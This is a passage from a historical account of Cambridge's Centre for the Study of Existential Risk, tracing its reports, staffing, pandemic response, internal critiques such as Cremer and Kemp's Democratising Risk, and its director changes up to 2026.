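The comments under the reports themselves are friendlier, with one exception. In late 2018 a reader asked what CSER hoped to gain from *Ground Zero Earth*, an exhibition on existential risk planned for February 2019. A staff member replied that the curator, Yasmine Rix, had raised the money herself, so taking part cost the centre little. He thought art could help people think about abstract risks but admitted he could not make a rigorous case for it.

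The exception was the argument about biodiversity in the comments under the May 2019 report. Belfield had answered a reader's question by calling biodiversity loss "a contributor to existential risk". A commenter called John asked for the mechanism and gave three reasons to doubt it existed. He estimated that species would have to keep dying out at the current rate for at least 200 years before diversity fell to the level of the Eocene, a period tens of millions of years ago when new species flourished. He also argued that ecosystems usually decline gradually, which leaves time to respond, and that the services people get from nature depend mostly on local ecosystems, not on the global number of species.

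John also noticed that Belfield had cited a paper by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza which concluded, contrary to Belfield's position, that extinctions are "perhaps not an existential risk". CSER knew the paper well, as it came from the centre's own special issue of *Futures*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded much of this. He wrote that CSER had no official position and that he personally leaned towards Kareiva and Carranza's view. He agreed that there was little evidence for sudden ecosystem shifts, and he would not advise people to choose conservation as a top career for reducing existential risk. He still thought the subject deserved a small part of CSER's effort, because nobody yet understood how biodiversity loss might interact with climate change and other pressures. Belfield restated his claim in a weaker form, saying that researchers should examine whether ecosystem shifts make societies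 less able to withstand other disasters.

John was not satisfied, and replied that almost any political or economic problem could weaken a society in that way. He had seen no evidence that biodiversity loss was among the worst. He worried that someone as influential as Dasgupta would draw politicians' limited attention away from greater dangers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that one concern did not have to crowd out another. Existential risk had been "a flaky-seeming topic not so long ago", he wrote, and Dasgupta's review would show governments that people connected with the field did useful work on problems governments already recognised. Officials might then, he thought, listen when CSER raised stranger ones. Price had given a similar reason in 2015 for recruiting eminent advisers. John won the narrow dispute, since CSER's co-director agreed with most of his case. Ó hÉigeartaigh's longer-term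 argument is plausible, but the four board reports contain no clear example of a government that sought CSER's help with a familiar problem and later acted on an existential one.

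## The pandemic, shorter reports and a new director: 2020 to 2024

Three of the eight items in the June 2020 newsletter deal with Covid-19, which had by then sent CSER's staff home. The newsletter opens with the news that *The Economist* had interviewed Haydn Belfield and Rumtin Sepasspour for a front-page story about catastrophic risks, but CSER did not tell subscribers what the magazine had concluded.

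An article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted that AI could help in the pandemic but warned that rapidly expanding its use would bring new risks. It called on researchers to find ways of doing "ethics with urgency", so that nobody could use the crisis as a reason to skip ethics.

CSER then reported its response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, which proposed regulation that would require independent testing centres to check high-risk uses of AI. CSER urged the Commission to keep this requirement and "not water it down". The regulation would be binding, so more was at stake than in 2019, when Avin and Belfield had advised on voluntary guidelines.

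Two items are about talks. Luke Kemp had joined a panel on climate change with David Wallace-Wells, author of *The Uninhabitable Earth*, and Martin Rees had appeared at the Cheltenham Science Festival and on Sky News, where he discussed life after the pandemic. The monthly TERRA list follows, and the newsletter ends with news from partners. FHI researchers had led a Covid-19 preprint that found schools might play a surprisingly large part in spreading the virus, and the Future of Life Institute had released a podcast on AI with Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell.

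The board report for May to September 2020 covers the same month and is many times longer than the newsletter, but it adds little about the work that appears in both. It describes CSER's advice to the Commission in almost the same two sentences, adding only that the submission defended the plan on technical, policy, practical and ethical grounds and suggested some specific requirements (CSER, 2020). It also includes the AI article's three-sentence abstract, but the newsletter had already given the gist.

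The June newsletter covered what CSER was saying in public but included almost nothing about how the centre was coping. It didn't mention recruitment, remote working or the coming conference. It also left out several pieces of advice in the board report, including a warning about armed forces buying AI systems before they are safe, and a study of whether Cambridge should sell the fossil fuel investments in its £3.5 billion of assets. Other issues may have covered some of this.

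### Covid-19 and the grant to August 2024

CSER had been working on pandemics for years. On 21 January 2020, Catherine Rhodes and Des Browne spoke at a closed briefing for members of Parliament on why government departments struggle to coordinate against biological threats. The winter report, published in April, covered the briefing in one line of a list, after the entry for a meeting with an American diplomat.

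In its winter report, CSER listed three events as postponed because of the pandemic: public lectures by Nick Robins in March and Matthew Adler in June, and the third Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, due in April. It also postponed several visits, including one by Edward Elliot of Australia's foreign ministry, who had planned to study how Australia, Britain and the United States manage catastrophic biological risks.

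By September the staff were working entirely from home, and CSER wrote that much of its research could continue remotely. It added two briefing notes on the pandemic, one about the effects on mental health and the other about AI and data, including the National Health Service's contact-tracing app. CSER did not say in the report whether officials had used either note.

The conference moved online, to 16–19 November, and stayed invitation-only. CSER's autumn report described it as upcoming, but CSER did not post the report until 2 December, thirteen days after the conference ended. Adler's lecture was delayed by two years, and CSER listed an in-person public lecture by him among its highlights for the summer of 2022.

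CSER continued to recruit during this time, and in the winter report it announced up to three posts for research associates and one for a senior research associate. The posts were open to people from any relevant field and paid for by "a grant which runs through to August 2024". CSER did not name the funder beside the posts, but the most likely candidate is the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity. In the same report, CSER thanked the trust for a five-year grant that, with matching donations and other grants, would support its research from 2019 to 2024. The other large grant in the report, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, was for a new project called "A Science of Global Risk", but CSER had already filled that project's three posts.

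The autumn report lists six new researchers, four of whom match the posts exactly. Freya Jephcott would study epidemics that go unnoticed, Tom Hobson would study the military use of new technologies, especially biological ones, and Matthijs Maas would study the international governance of AI. Jess Whittlestone took the senior post. The other two joined separate projects, John Burden on types of advanced AI and Alex McLaughlin on global justice.

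The two reports list eight new staff whom CSER had not announced before. The lists add up to ten, but Burden is in both, and Whittlestone had already appeared among the new researchers in the May 2019 report, when CSER shared her with CFI. Eight was still a good result for a centre that had struggled to hire anyone in 2014.

CSER was less careful in assigning credit for its work in Parliament. In a caption in the winter report, it described the campaign for a Future Generations Bill as "based on CSER research" and enabled by a parliamentary group that "CSER founded", but Cambridge students had launched the group, mentored by CSER researchers.

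### Four short reports

From 2021, the reports on CSER's website open with a summary of a few bullet points, which was probably all that most readers read. These summaries omit the abstracts that had filled the earlier reports and identify papers only by subject.

| Period | Papers | Policy or other reports | Listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2021 | 12 | 5 | – |
| September–December 2021 | 10 | 5 | – |
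| January–March 2022 | 5 | 4 | – |
| April–August 2022 | 7 | None listed | 2 preprints, 1 comment piece |

The papers total 34, but the overlap in September 2021 makes that figure unreliable. Both lists for 2021 include work on future foods, which could be one paper or two because the summaries don't give titles. CSER also introduced the highlights for May to September 2021, a five-month period, as those of "the last three months", and did the same for the following four months. Either CSER left that introduction in from a template, or the counts cover less time than the periods in the headings.

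In the last report, CSER counted two preprints and a comment piece separately from the seven papers. If it included such items among the twelve papers in 2021, the comparable fall would be from twelve to ten rather than to seven.

CSER's policy work was now mostly about Britain's preparations for disaster. In the summer of 2021, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh met the government minister Penny Mordaunt and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinated the government's emergency planning. CSER also contributed to *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and wrote that the report had been well received "at the highest levels", without naming anyone or mentioning a decision that followed.

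Firmer evidence comes from *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee's report on how the government assesses and plans for national emergencies. In its own report for late 2021, CSER wrote that its work featured "prominently" there, and the committee did use evidence from CSER's researchers. According to CSER, the committee cited Simon Beard's advice that the government's thinking about future risks should be "transparent, open to challenge" and include a diverse group of people.

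CSER's summary leaves out that two of its own people, Rees and Browne, sat on the committee. The citation is therefore weaker evidence of CSER's reputation among outsiders than it appears in the summary. Their membership was not improper, since the Lords appoints members to such committees partly for what they know, and the other members had to agree to the report.

In its report for late 2021, CSER also listed a horizon scan, done with the World Health Organization (WHO), of research that could be used for harm as well as good. In the next report, it mentioned another publication with the WHO. It gave no title for either. Co-writing a document with an international body is a more concrete achievement than briefing one, but it is unclear what the WHO did with the results.

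The last two reports also reflect events outside the centre. Paul Ingram, who had joined in late 2021 to help coordinate the research, soon commented in the media on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the report for April to August 2022, CSER said the media had been particularly interested in its work on the war, volcanic eruptions and catastrophic climate change. Two researchers, whom CSER did not name, had left for other organisations.

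### A critique the reports passed over

In December 2021, Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI finished *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a long critique of how their own field worked. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. By this they meant three beliefs: that humans should explore becoming something more than human, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that the very long-term future matters overwhelmingly.

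The combination affects what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's influential definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that, under this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction through nuclear war. They thought most people would reject this.

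They also offered some evidence that the underlying beliefs are rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp conceded that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they objected to letting one unusual view decide which risks matter when so much is uncertain, particularly if it could justify dangerous or exceptional measures in the name of safety. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, borrow better methods from other kinds of risk assessment, recruit more varied colleagues and give the public a say in policy.

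The weak point of Cremer and Kemp's criticism is its target. They called the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type" and accepted that many publications share only parts of it, so a researcher who worries about pandemics for ordinary reasons can fairly reply that the criticism does not apply to them. CSER could have said the same, since its own definition of existential risk does not mention technological maturity. The point about money was harder to avoid, because Cremer and Kemp named Tallinn and Elon Musk, a member of CSER's advisory board, among the field's rich backers.

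*Democratising Risk* does not match any of the ten subjects in CSER's summary for late 2021. No copy of the full report has been found, so it may mention the paper. Timing could also explain the absence, since Cremer and Kemp checked one of their figures on 1 December and CSER's news index dates the report to 13 December. But the paper does not match any subject in the next report either, and it is missing from the headlines CSER published between 17 December and 21 January, which include a paper on asteroid defence and a report on nuclear disarmament.

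The omission was probably not censorship. In its winter report of 2019–20, CSER had printed the abstracts of two papers critical of the field. One criticised the field's continued reliance on badly made estimates of risk, and the other blamed its political and philosophical background for its slow progress. Years later CSER advertised *An Anthology of Global Risk*, whose second chapter is the paper by Cremer and Kemp. Staff may have left the paper out of the reports because it was a preprint, or because it would have been awkward to put before donors. Supporters who relied on the reports would not have known that one of CSER's researchers had just published a broad challenge to the field.

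The argument continued at CSER in May 2023, when the centre and FHI held a four-day workshop on "pluralisms" in the study of existential risk. Some attendees then wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, in which they accepted that the field did not yet have the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed.

### Looking for a director

The periodic reports appear to have ended, so the main source for these years is CSER's news page. Much of the news was about who would run the centre. In 2021, when it had about thirty staff, CSER advertised for a deputy director, a new role (CSER, 2021). On 1 July 2022 it began looking for a director to lead its 25 researchers (CSER, 2022). It had money to pay the director for five years and expected to raise more.

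The search for a director took most of a year. CSER (2023) announced on 15 May that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would start as director in July. Connelly had written about American state secrecy and the campaign against population growth, and had helped the US Department of Homeland Security forecast threats to infrastructure. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director, stayed to concentrate on AI governance and safety.

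Much of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a familiar source. The institute's *University of Cambridge*, a page about a $1 million grant, says the support paid for the full five-year post and that CSER could not have recruited a director without it. Seven years after Ó hÉigeartaigh appealed for unrestricted money, CSER still needed a special donation to pay its director.

That November the university launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, with CSER as one of its founding centres. According to CSER's announcement, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), the institute also houses CFI and the Centre for Human-inspired AI. CSER had spun off CFI eight years earlier, and the two now belonged to the same organisation. CSER did not say in the announcement whether joining the institute made its own position more secure.

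CSER (2024) published a statement on the goals and values of its community on 11 March. The signatories wrote that everyone affected by global risks must have a say in how society responds, that researchers should be open about their evidence and reasoning, and that concern for distant threats must not mean neglecting present injustice. They recalled that eminent academics had wrongly predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and that the birth-control campaigns that followed had done harm. Connelly, whose book *Fatal Misconception* is about those campaigns, was the first to sign.

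Much of the statement is close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for, and Kemp signed it. So did CSER's three founders and Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* Cremer and Kemp had given as an example of the techno-utopian approach. It seems more likely that critics and their targets could all sign because the statement commits them to little than because they had moved closer together. It contains no proposal for how the public would take part or who would check that researchers were being open.

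### AI policy and an open conference

CSER's headlines from 2023 and 2024 regularly mention AI. Its researchers responded to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and that November they commented on the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed at an AI safety summit in Britain. They also repeatedly discussed "compute", the processing power needed to train AI systems, as something governments could regulate. In March 2023, CSER and its partners called a British government review of compute "a missed opportunity", and CSER was still discussing compute a year later.

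The clearest example of a CSER researcher taking part in government action came on 22 May 2024. CSER's *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme on AI safety* reports that Avin would join the government's AI Safety Institute on secondment and lead its grants for research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* confirms his role and names CSER as his employer. It is usually unclear whether anyone listened to CSER's researchers, but here Avin would help to spend public money himself. However, the programme was the government's, and the appointment is more evidence of Avin's standing than of the influence of any particular advice from CSER.

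In September 2024, CSER held its fifth conference on catastrophic risk. The 2018 and 2020 meetings had been by invitation, but according to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), students, researchers and officials from any discipline could offer a contribution to this one, and the tickets sold out.

The five main sessions covered new and neglected dangers, risks that spread from one system to another, disaster preparation, international governance and history. The programme listed 25 talks in these sessions, only two of them by CSER's own researchers. Speakers discussed flooding in the Himalayas, New Zealand's chances after a nuclear war and African perspectives on existential risk. Only two talks had AI in the title, although the subject took up much of CSER's news.

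Connelly opened one session as co-chair and joined a panel on the field's recent history. By November, CSER was looking for his successor because Columbia had made him a vice dean responsible for AI. He had held the five-year post for less than a year and a half. The new post was for one year, and CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) makes a permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's degree. The new director would also have to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", a task CSER had set in almost the same words in 2022.

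CSER (2024) planned to open the degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, to students in October 2025 and described it as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. S.M. Amadae has since become director. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge reported her warning that a new nuclear arms race may be under way.
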